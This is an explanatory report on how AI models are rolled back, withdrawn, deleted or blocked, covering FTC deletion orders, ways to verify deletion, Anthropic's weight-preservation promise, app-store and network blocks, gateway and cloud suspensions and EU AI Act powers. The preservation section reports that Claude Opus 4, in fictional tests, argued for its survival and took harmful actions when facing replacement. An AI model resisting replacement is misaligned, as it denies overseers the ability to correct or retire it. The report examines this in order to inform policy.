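A rollback changes only future answers. Many of Grok's July posts stayed on X until someone deleted them. In one widely viewed thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It tagged an account that appeared to have nothing to do with her, and the video dated from at least 2021, four years before the floods (NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)). Deleting the post would not correct what people had already read or remove the copies they had made.

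Agents can leave more behind, such as sent emails, purchases and altered code. To find this damage, the operator needs a log of which model version and prompt handled each task. The operator also has to decide whether tasks in progress should stop, continue on the older version, or finish on the faulty one.

A faulty version can save notes to a user's memory, and those notes can also affect the version that replaces it. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. After a rollback, an operator may therefore need to review or remove notes the faulty version saved.

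## Withdrawing a model, deleting its weights or preserving them

Sometimes no filter, prompt or earlier version solves the problem, and the developer has to take the model out of service. The developer can then leave the weights on its servers, move them to offline storage, or destroy them.

### Retirement, offline storage and destruction

Developers routinely retire old models to free computing power for new ones. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "deprecated" model still works but customers should move off it, while requests to a "retired" model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. For example, it announced on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. An emergency withdrawal would leave no time for notice, so every product that depended on the model would stop working at once.

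A model may stay in use after its developer retires it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate on their clouds, so either company could still be serving a model that Anthropic has retired. Deprecation can also last for months. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, in June 2026 and had not set a retirement date by late November.

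| What happens to the weights | Who could run the model | What a restart requires | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay on networked machines | The developer's staff | Loading the weights onto servers | Theft over the network; unannounced internal use |
| They go into offline storage | People with physical access and the keys | Retrieving and decrypting the file | Theft by insiders; accidental loss |
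| The developer destroys them | Nobody, unless another copy exists | Training a new model | Copies elsewhere |

Deleting a model's weights prevents a new owner, a careless employee or an executive who wants the revenue back from restarting it, and prevents thieves from stealing the weights later. If thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the stored weights each year, they have about a one in three chance of stealing them within 20 years (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>). The theft would do less harm if other developers had released equally capable models by then, as Anthropic expects to happen with Mythos. Deletion therefore prevents the most harm when the model is far ahead of publicly available models.

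Deleting a model's weights destroys evidence. Investigators who have the weights can rerun the prompts from an incident and find out whether the fault lay in the model, its instructions or a filter. Without the weights, they have only the logs. Researchers also can't study the deleted model with methods developed later, and the developer loses a version it might need to roll back to.

### American deletion orders

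The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models. In most of these cases, it was punishing the company for how it had obtained its data. None of the orders described here involved a general-purpose model that was too dangerous to run.

The first was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data through an app. The company did not contest the case, and the FTC's *Final Order*, issued in November 2019, gave it ten days from the order's effective date to delete the data and any work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from it, including algorithms and equations. The company also had to name everyone it had shared the data with and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In July 2019 the FTC had accepted settlements that also required two individuals in the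 case, Nix and Kogan, to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information, according to the definition quoted by Washington Legal Foundation (2021). Read literally, that definition covered any model trained on even one user's face. The company also had to report on its compliance after a year, and MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* notes that the FTC promised to publish the report. Publishing it lets outsiders read what the company says it deleted, but doesn't give them a way to verify the deletion.

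Similar orders followed against Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast, according to a review by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski in Jotwell, an online law journal. The Rite Aid order went further in two ways. The FTC objected to the pharmacy chain's use of facial recognition as well as the data collection. It also made Rite Aid tell third parties that had received the data to delete any models they had trained on it, though Rite Aid could not enforce this because the third parties had not signed the settlement.

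Kaminski reviews two critiques of these orders. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Daniel Wilf-Townsend describes the FTC's practice as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any unlawful data requires deleting the whole model. He argues that this makes little sense for a large language model, because the unlawful data may account for very little of the model's value. He proposes that courts estimate that share and consider alternatives such as further training or filtering. Kaminski replies that such estimates would be difficult, and that deletion has the advantage of not requiring anyone to put a monetary value on the harm.

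Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that regulators have used the term "algorithmic disgorgement" for two different remedies. One takes away what a company gained from unlawful data. The other works like a product recall and removes a harmful model from use, even if the company built it lawfully. Lee notes that recalls usually escalate from warning labels and small repairs to a halt in production and refunds, whereas deletion skips the milder steps. She also objects that deletion often harms the wrong people. The company at fault may be elsewhere in the supply chain and lose little, while innocent firms that built on the model lose their products.

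This objection is stronger for models like Claude or GPT than for most of the systems the FTC has dealt with. If a court ordered a developer to delete a model because of unlawful training data, the travel company in the earlier example would lose its booking assistant, although the company had done nothing wrong. Lee accepts that deletion may still be right when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great. A model that could help people build biological weapons might meet that test, but withdrawing it would stop the immediate harm as quickly as deleting it would.

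The FTC has recently become less keen on deletion. At a conference on 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*), though he added that the agency had not ruled out any option. One commissioner's remark does not bind the FTC, but its recent settlements are consistent with what he said. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion, nor did one the FTC announced on the day Meador spoke.

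### Clarifai's deletion in April 2026

That day's settlement concerned the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 gave nearly 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company that OkCupid's founders had invested in. OkCupid did not tell the users or restrict what Clarifai could do with the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

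The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) names two defendants, Match Group Americas and Humor Rainbow, which owns OkCupid. It forbids them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data and requires them to file sworn compliance reports. Clarifai is not a defendant, and the order does not require anyone to delete data or models.

Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, according to Reuters, which saw the document (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*). On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models it had built from the photos and had never passed the data to anyone else. Trahan welcomed the deletion but said the FTC should have demanded more.

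The public evidence that the models are gone is Clarifai's own statement, relayed by a politician's office. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Nearly 12 years passed between the transfer and the deletion, long enough for Clarifai to have licensed a model to others or used it to build new ones. The Next Web notes that nobody outside the company knows whether such models survive. An order like the one against Cambridge Analytica would have required someone at Clarifai to swear that the models had been deleted, and to risk prosecution for perjury if the statement was false.

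### How a developer could prove deletion

If an inspector knows which device held a model's weights, the developer can offer better evidence than its word that they were deleted. One method is a proof of secure erasure. The inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, overwriting whatever was there, and the device then has to prove that it holds all of the data. In the simplest version, described in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), the device sends the data back. If the data matches, the device had no room left for the weights.

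Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, describe a 2010 version with a much shorter reply. The device calculates a short code from the random data, using the last bits to arrive as the key. It cannot start until it has received everything, so it must store all the earlier data while it waits. The inspector does the same calculation and compares the codes.

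A dishonest device could pass the data to a second machine, which would calculate the code while the first kept its memory intact. Most protocols therefore assume that the device is cut off from outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this assumption with three protocols that work if the device's connection to a helper is relatively slow. The inspector times a series of replies, and a device that has to consult a helper answers too late. Servers in a data centre have very fast connections to each other, so inspectors would probably still have to disconnect them.

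These protocols are for removing malware from small, cheap devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues tried seven of them on three microcontrollers with between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory, and slow devices took several seconds. One terabyte of model weights would be over two million times the size of the largest memory in the test. One protocol needs computation that grows with the square of the memory, which rules it out at this scale. For others, the computation grows only in proportion to the memory, but the inspector has to send enough data to fill all of it. If the weights were on a server with 20 terabytes of storage, filling it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about four and a half hours, which is feasible for a known set of machines.

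Some of the better-proven protocols guarantee the erasure of only part of the memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee covers 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory. At the same percentage, the guarantee would leave out two terabytes of the 20-terabyte server, enough to hold the weights twice. This kind of erasure is also not meant to prevent forensic recovery, so a developer worried about theft from discarded drives would have to destroy them as well.

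If the developer has encrypted every stored copy of the weights, it can act more quickly by destroying the key, which makes even backups in distant vaults unreadable. This fails if somebody has copied the key or if an unencrypted copy remains, for example in the memory of a server running the model. A key is only a few dozen bytes long, so a developer could keep it on a small device of the kind researchers have already tested. An inspector could then verify that the device no longer held the key, but not that nobody had copied it beforehand.

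Hardware attestation provides evidence about the software that carries out a deletion. A security chip in the server holds a secret signing key that its manufacturer installed. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the developer cannot reuse an old reply. The chip measures the software loaded on the server and signs the measurement together with the number. The inspector checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of an approved program, which deletes the weights and cannot export them. If the measurements match and the program reports that it has finished, the inspector has good evidence of the deletion. The inspector still has to trust the chip, and gets no evidence about servers that were not checked.

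Inspectors can also use logs to trace where the file has been. A complete log lists each copy, who made it and where it went. Inspectors can then visit the machines, check serial numbers and interview staff. The Cambridge Analytica order gave the FTC access to the company's computer equipment and passwords. But a log does not show copies made before it began or by someone who knew how to avoid it.

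### Copies that nobody has listed

An inspector can use any of these methods to confirm that a particular copy is gone, but not that no other copy exists, because erasing one file leaves no trace on the others. The inspector therefore needs a complete list of copies, since a single missing one is enough to run the model again. If a developer has made 50 copies and its records have a 98% chance of including each one, the chance that they include all 50 is only 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%.

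Backups of the weights are easy to miss because software often makes them automatically and keeps them for a fixed period. Cloud partners may also hold copies, and the developer may have to rely on their statements. Thieves will not report stolen copies. The longer a model has been in service and the more platforms it has run on, the less an inspector should rely on a list of copies that appears complete.

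Fine-tuned versions need separate treatment. Some contain a full, slightly altered set of the original weights and will still run after the developer deletes the original. Others consist of a small file of changes that works only with the original, so deleting the original disables them. A developer that keeps fine-tuned versions on its own servers can find both kinds, but it cannot access copies that customers have downloaded.

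A model trained on another model's answers can reproduce some of its abilities without containing any of its weights. If Anthropic deleted every copy of a Claude model, the companies it accuses of mass copying would still have the millions of answers they collected. An order that covers anything derived "in whole or in part" from unlawful data could arguably extend to a company's own models trained on such answers, but it would not bind a foreign competitor that had trained its models the same way.

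### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is cheap, and Anthropic called this a small, low-cost step. The company still retires models because keeping them available to the public costs much more, and that cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

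Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models even after better ones appear, and researchers can still learn from old models. Anthropic also thinks, more speculatively, that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement could affect. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to resist replacement if their weights are preserved.

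Reducing models' resistance to being replaced is a plausible reason to preserve their weights, but the evidence that it would work is indirect. Tests show that some models resist replacement in invented situations, but Anthropic's announcement does not report measuring whether its promise to preserve weights changes their behaviour. The promise could work only if a model believed it, and Anthropic says that a model's answers about retirement can depend on how far it trusts the company.

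Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models, but did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had become attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for those users.

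Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, about six months after giving notice, but kept it available to paying subscribers in its app and to API customers who asked for access. In its interview the model expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter for at least three months, with staff reviewing and posting what it writes. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) adds that the company is not promising to do the same for every model. When a developer says it has "retired" a model, regulators should therefore ask whether anyone can still use it.

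### Deletion orders and sealed storage

The November announcement did not mention any exceptions, so it was unclear what Anthropic would do if a court ordered it to delete a model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, clarified this in January. Under it, the company will keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete them. Anthropic could therefore obey a deletion order without breaking its promise, although it could still oppose the order in court.

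The promise may also have conflicted with Anthropic's own safety rules. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force when the company made the promise, covered models that need stronger security than Anthropic can immediately provide. Anthropic could first take interim measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else, but it would delete the weights if such measures could not adequately reduce the risk. The company expected such cases to be rare, and they might well count as extreme under the constitution. It replaced version 2.2 with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026.

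The exception weakens the safety argument for the promise. Dangerous models are the most likely to face a deletion order, and their resistance would matter most. If fear of destruction makes models resist, a promise that lapses in extreme cases reassures these models the least. An exception is still necessary, because Anthropic's promise to a model cannot override the law.

Sealed storage might let a developer satisfy a regulator and still keep its promise to preserve the weights. The developer would encrypt the weights, destroy all unencrypted copies and divide the key among independent custodians, such as a court, a regulator and a research institute. It could divide the key so that any three of five custodians could rebuild it, but two could learn nothing from their shares. Nobody could restart the model alone, and investigators could still apply for access to the weights.

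Suppose each custodian has an independent 2% chance each year of having its share stolen. The chance that thieves obtain at least three of the five shares in one year is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 if one custodian held the whole key. Stolen shares accumulate, so over 20 years the chance rises to about 21%. If the custodians replace all the shares every year, so that old ones no longer work with new ones, the 20-year chance falls to about 0.16%. The risk would be much higher if all five used software with the same flaw. Thieves would also need the encrypted file.

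The Cambridge Analytica order offers a partial precedent. The company could delay deleting data and anything derived from it while a government agency requested their preservation or the law required it. Once that duty ended, the company had 30 days to swear that it had deleted them. A court could use similar terms to seal a model while investigators study it. A temporary seal would only postpone the conflict with Anthropic's promise, because Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights for the life of the company and says it will try to preserve them even beyond that.

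Whether a permanent seal would be acceptable depends on why the regulator wants the model gone. A seal could be enough if the aim is to stop a company profiting from unlawful data, because the company could not use the model. It would be less satisfactory if the weights contain private information that the people concerned want erased. For a model whose theft could cause mass casualties, even a 0.16% chance of theft over 20 years might be too high, and the regulator would have to weigh that risk against what researchers could still learn from the weights.

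## App stores, cloud platforms, resellers and network blocks

Many people reach a model through companies other than its developer. They install an app from Apple's or Google's store, use a cloud platform, or go through a gateway, which offers many developers' models through one interface. Internet providers carry the traffic. All these companies can cut off some of a model's users, and governments have turned to them when a developer was abroad or would not act.

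The times in the table are rough estimates of how long a cut-off takes once somebody has decided on it. The decision itself can take weeks.

| Company | What it can cut | How fast | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | New downloads and updates, in one country or everywhere | Hours | Installed copies; the website; the API |
| Cloud company that runs the model | All requests to its own servers | Minutes to hours | The developer's own service; other clouds |
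| Gateway | Requests from its own customers | Minutes | Every other route |
| Internet provider | Its subscribers' connections to particular sites | Hours to days | Workarounds; all users in other countries |

### Removing an app

A chatbot app mostly sends text to the developer's servers. When a store removes the app, new users can't install it from there, but copies already on people's phones keep working. Suppose an app has 2 million users, gains 20,000 a day and loses none. A month after its removal, it has 2 million users instead of 2.6 million. Removal therefore limits an app most when it is still spreading quickly. It can also hinder a repair, because existing users usually stop receiving updates.

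The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app topped Apple's US app store. Regulators objected to the company's handling of personal data, as Christakis and Raj (2026) describe in *DeepSeek One Year Later*. On 29 January, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it had removed the app from Italian app stores. The authority confirmed this but found that the website still worked and that people who had already registered could still use the service. The next day it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data by any route.

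In South Korea, DeepSeek withdrew its app from app stores on 15 February at the regulator's request, but existing users kept their access. The regulator had found that the company was sending the text of users' prompts to a Chinese cloud firm without telling them. DeepSeek blocked these transfers on 10 April, almost eight weeks after the app's removal. It also appointed a local representative and published a privacy policy in Korean, and the app returned on 28 April. The removal probably gave DeepSeek a reason to cooperate, but it did not protect existing users.

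### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

DeepSeek was less cooperative in Germany. On 6 May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked the company to withdraw its app from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek, which had no office in the EU, did none of these.

Kamp's office then reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It addressed the notices to the companies' Irish subsidiaries (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025), which are subject to EU law. A platform that receives such a notice must review it promptly and decide what to do, but it does not have to remove anything.

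In August, Google said it did not intend to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, records that both companies refused. The commissioner planned to use the stores' complaints procedure next. If that failed, the office might go to an out-of-court settlement body, whose decisions do not bind the stores either. The app was still available in Germany at the end of January 2026, seven months after the notice.

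The legal scholar Théodore Christakis thinks Kamp used the wrong legal tool, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his two objections. First, Kamp's case rests on the EU's rules for transferring personal data abroad, but under EU regulators' guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from its users is not making a "transfer". DeepSeek may well have broken other data protection rules. His second objection is that the notice pressed Apple and Google to judge a complex privacy dispute. He would prefer a binding order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, which the company could challenge in court, and he would reserve it for uncooperative companies with no base in the EU.

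The disagreement over "transfers" supports his second objection. If specialists in data protection law cannot agree whether DeepSeek broke the rule that Kamp cited, the staff who review apps at Apple and Google are poorly placed to decide. But Kamp had already asked DeepSeek directly, without success, and her office calls the notice a pragmatic way to deal with serious violations. The notice was quick to send, but the stores refused it, so the situation for German users was the same as in May.

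### Apple's private threat over Grok

On 9 January 2026, three Democratic US senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, responded to Grok's sexualised images by calling on Apple and Google to remove both Grok and X from their app stores until X had dealt with the violations (Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026)). Removing X would have kept new users off the whole social network because of one of its features.

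The senators also accused the stores of double standards. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the stores' inaction over Grok with how quickly they removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. The senators considered those apps lawful. When a government gets an app removed through informal pressure, the developer has no order to appeal.

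Apple was already pressing xAI in private. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, which describes a letter from Apple to the senators, Apple rejected an update to the Grok app and warned that it might remove the app. Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store* quotes Apple as saying that X "had substantially resolved its violations" by then but the Grok app had not. Apple approved a later version after further changes.

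Apple's review covered the separate Grok app, which X had left out of the limits it announced on 14 January. The threat also did not harm honest users, because the app stayed in the store while xAI changed it. Apple described the approved app as "substantially improved" but did not publish its demands, so outsiders could not judge whether the improvement was enough.

### How Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok

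Governments can also tell internet providers to block a service. When somebody opens a website, their device first looks up the site's numerical address on a domain name system (DNS) server. Most people use their provider's DNS server by default. The provider can block the site by setting that server to withhold the address or return a false one.

Users can get around a DNS block by choosing a different DNS server in their device's settings. A virtual private network (VPN) also works, because it encrypts the user's traffic and sends it through a computer in another country. A provider can also block the site's numerical address. Changing the DNS server doesn't get around this block, but a VPN does, and the block may also cut off access to unrelated sites that share the address.

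Network blocks are also imprecise. Because websites encrypt their traffic, a provider can usually tell which site a subscriber visits but not what they do there. It therefore cannot block Grok's image tools and leave its text answers available. Grok is also built into X, so a provider would struggle to block it there without blocking X.

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January 2026, the day after xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, and Malaysia followed on Sunday. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards. The companies pointed to systems for users to report abuse, which the regulator judged insufficient to prevent harm (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The regulator called the block "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until effective safeguards were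 in place (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

Many users got around the blocks almost immediately. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* notes that many VPNs are cheap or free, and quotes a post from Grok's account calling the Malaysian DNS block "pretty lightweight". A chatbot is not a reliable source on how a network block works, but IBTimes UK's *Malaysia Bans Grok* also describes users sharing guides to changing their DNS settings, which would help only against a DNS block.

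These reports don't show what share of users got around the blocks, or how many of those were abusers. People who want to make abusive images may try harder to get around a block than casual users. Suppose a tenth of users make nine-tenths of the abusive images, and half of that group get around the block, compared with 5% of other users. On these invented figures, the block would stop about 55% of the abusive images and, if everyone had used Grok equally for harmless purposes, about 90% of the harmless use. Honest users would lose far more of their access than abusers would.

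The Philippines imposed its own ban on 16 January and lifted it on 21 January, according to ContentAsia. It imposed the ban two days after X announced its new limits, so the announcement alone had evidently not satisfied the Philippine authorities. Indonesia and Malaysia also restored access, and Malaysia's regulator promised to watch X closely. The blocks may have helped bring about X's new limits, but nobody can isolate their effect because Apple, the US senators and British and European regulators were also pressing X in the same fortnight.

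### How a suspension reaches gateways

A gateway can do little to keep a model available when its developer suspends it. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a typical gateway, which lets customers call models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in the same way. The gateway forwards each request to whoever runs the model. If the developer's servers stop responding, requests through the gateway fail too.

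Anthropic received the US order against Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026 and disabled the model for all users the same day, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told gateway customers that the suspension covered all users, that other Anthropic models still worked, and that it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return. On 13 June, Netlify added a note to *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026), which it had published three days before the order, saying that requests would fail until Anthropic restored access. Because the suspension covered everyone, neither company had to identify affected customers or check anyone's nationality.

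Customers can still reach a suspended model if the suspension closes only one of a gateway's routes to it. Some gateways buy the same model from both the developer and a cloud company, and their software may switch to the second supplier when the first stops responding. LLM Gateway, for example, offered Fable 5 through both Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes a separate case in which LLM Gateway closed both routes at once over a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic. The company also removed Fable 5 from automatic selection, so its software would not substitute it for another model, and returned a clear error to customers who requested it by name.

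It is not clear from the notice whose conduct caused the problem, but every customer of the gateway lost the model. As with the travel company's booking assistant, the developer cannot single out one abuser unless the gateway gives it a way to tell customers apart.

### Who controls the switch at a cloud company

According to AWS (2026), it sells Fable 5 through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Bedrock is Amazon's own service for running models and keeps customers' data within AWS. Claude Platform on AWS gives AWS customers access to Anthropic's platform.

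The distinction affects who can stop the model. On Anthropic's platform, Anthropic can switch the model off, and AWS can at most stop its own customers from reaching it. On Bedrock, AWS runs the servers, so it could stop the model without Anthropic's help. Anthropic depends on AWS to carry out a suspension there, and if AWS refused, it could keep running the model on its servers while Anthropic relied on its contract or a court. A government that wants to be sure of stopping a model therefore needs an order that covers the cloud companies as well as the developer.

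In June 2026, AWS's Bedrock suspended Fable 5 on the same day as Anthropic, and the two companies did not come into conflict. AWS had given its customers no reason to expect the suspension. Its *Claude Fable 5* documentation listed an end of life no sooner than 9 June 2027, a year after the launch, but access ended after three days.

Service came back less evenly than it had stopped. On 30 June Anthropic announced that its own products would offer Fable 5 again the next day, and that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a test at 3:50 p.m. on 1 July in Japan, when it was still 30 June in California. The model answered through Bedrock's American servers. Requests through Bedrock's worldwide routing option failed, as did requests through Mantle, another AWS interface,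 which returned errors in all five regions tested indicating that the model did not exist. The tester had not tried either of these routes before the suspension, so the failures may be unrelated to it. Even so, developers should test each route separately after stopping or restoring a model, since routes covered by the same status page can give different results.

Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, announced the model's return to Vercel on 1 July and explained that Anthropic requires prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. This rule matters most on other companies' platforms, where the developer may otherwise see little of what customers do.

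Anthropic has since extended such rules to its partners more formally. AWS (2026) describes the later Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", which means extra policies on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever a company offers it. Eligible AWS customers can meet the requirements while keeping their data in a cloud environment they control. AWS seems to have already been enforcing a retention rule for Fable 5 in software and not only by contract, because one of the errors in Classmethod's test was that the default data-retention setting was not available for that model.

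### The case for and against using intermediaries

These companies are useful to governments mainly because they are few and easy to locate. Two stores supply most phone apps, and three large clouds offer Claude. Kamp could not make DeepSeek comply from Berlin, but Apple and Google both had subsidiaries in the EU. A cloud company can also stop a model immediately for all its customers, however many accounts they hold.

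An intermediary can apply more pressure when the developer needs it more. xAI changed its app to stay in Apple's store. DeepSeek had less to lose in Europe, because most of its growth was elsewhere. Christakis and Raj report that its worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, and cite Microsoft research that put its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. They attribute its low share in the West to regulation. That may be partly right, but the app never left the German stores, and Western users also had ChatGPT and other strong competitors.

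Users who lose one way of reaching a model often find another, and whether this matters depends on the harm. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1, so a German user could switch to a European company that runs the same model. That would remove Kamp's objection, since the user's data need not go to China. If the danger were that the model helped people build weapons, switching would not remove it.

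Gateways make switching especially easy. After Fable 5 returned, Vercel's customers could list other models for the gateway to try whenever Anthropic refused a request. Zheng's example lists two weaker Claude models, but customers choose their own lists. On a gateway that offers many developers' models, a request blocked by Anthropic's classifier could go straight to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. The gateway could prevent this by not retrying requests that a developer had refused on safety grounds, but then the many honest customers whose requests were blocked by mistake would lose the retry too.

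Country-level blocks can similarly move harm elsewhere. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the Grok bans may signal to AI companies that safety is not negotiable, but warns that separate national bans may push harmful content into less regulated places, where vulnerable people have the weakest protections. It recommends that Southeast Asian countries cooperate on enforcement. With a shared standard, the developer would also know what it had to change to get every block lifted, instead of having to satisfy each regulator in turn.

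The lack of due process is easier to fix than displacement. A government could issue a public order that names the service and the harm, sets an expiry date and gives the developer a quick appeal. In an emergency, the order could take effect before the appeal. Apple's private threat achieved more than Berlin's public notice, but it worked because Apple chose to act, and xAI had no independent body to turn to if Apple was wrong. This gives a company whose interests may differ from the public's a lot of power over a service that millions of people use.

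## What European, British and Asian authorities can order

The EU, Italy, Britain and China all have laws under which an authority can publicly restrict an AI model or the service that offers it. The EU's AI Act deals with the dangers of general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many kinds of task. Italy has used data protection law, Britain would use a law on harmful online content, and China's rules mainly concern what models produce.

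| Power | Trigger | Narrowest measure | Widest measure | Time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of the Act, or concern about a large-scale risk | Steps to comply | Recall | No fixed limit; at least 21 days to answer findings before a fine | EU courts |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Corrective action | Recall or national ban | Up to 15 working days to comply | National courts |
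| Italian data protection orders | Actual or likely breach of data protection law | Warning | Permanent ban on processing data | Days in an emergency | Civil court |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Breach of a duty under the Act | Order to fix the breach | Court order blocking access | Usually months; less with an interim order | Tribunal or higher court |
| China's generative AI rules | Breach of those rules or of wider internet law | Warning | Suspension, closure or loss of licence | No fixed limit | Administrative review or lawsuit |

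### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, four linked powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission exercises these powers mainly through its AI Office.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It has to give its legal reasons and a deadline, and warn the provider about fines for misleading answers.

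Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Act uses this term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health or security. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets the Commission demand the weights, access to the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. With this access, evaluators could run the model without its safety classifiers and find out what a successful jailbreak would expose.

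Under Article 93, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk mitigation only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the text sets no such condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall. Read literally, it allows the Commission to request the recall of a model that the AI Office has not tested, though a court would probably still want evidence that the recall was necessary.

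The compliance option also has a gap. It covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. The extra duties for the most capable models, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, are in Article 55, which Article 93 does not mention. If a provider neglects those duties, the Commission can fine it, evaluate the model and then request mitigation, or go straight to a restriction.

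Article 93 does not define what counts as a restriction. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) suggests it could mean that particular versions or functions are unavailable in the EU. On that reading, the Commission could ask a provider to turn off one tool for European customers or to serve only those it has vetted.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out an Article 93 measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access,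 but Article 101 sets no separate maximum for these violations.

### What happens when a provider refuses a "request"

A provider that refuses a Commission "request" under Article 93 risks a fine. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that compliance should be "enforceable" through these requests. But Article 93 does not give the Commission a way to switch the model off, so a rich company could pay the fine and keep the model running.

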